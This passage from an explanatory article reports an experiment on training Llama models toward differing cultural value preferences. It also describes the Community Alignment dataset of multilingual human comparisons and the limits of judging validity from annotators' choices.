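To test whether this helps training, they tried to teach two Llama models each end of the two scales using four methods, including GRPO. Models trained on separately sampled responses, even from 21 different models, beat the original in little more than half of comparisons. Models trained on responses requested together won about 70 to 90 percent. In these tests, GPT-4o, not human annotators, both chose the preferred responses and judged the results. On a hand-labelled sample, it was right 86 percent of the time on the traditional–secular scale and 78 percent on the other. The experiment therefore shows that models learn a preference more easily when the choices include it, but not that the trained models represent real communities well.

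The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see where those people disagreed.

Of the four approaches, this one has the most evidence behind it, but it does not test validity. An annotator's choice shows that a response appealed to someone, not that its argument is sound. Annotators can also choose only from what a model wrote, and 40 percent of the sets requested together still had no traditional response. A model asked for diverse answers about compulsory voting may offer arguments about liberty, duty, fairness and turnout, none of which reflects a Christadelphian's view. Annotators explained their choices in their own words in 44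 percent of comparisons. A developer could use these explanations to ask for any view that all four responses had missed, then check it with other members of the community before adding it to the reference set.
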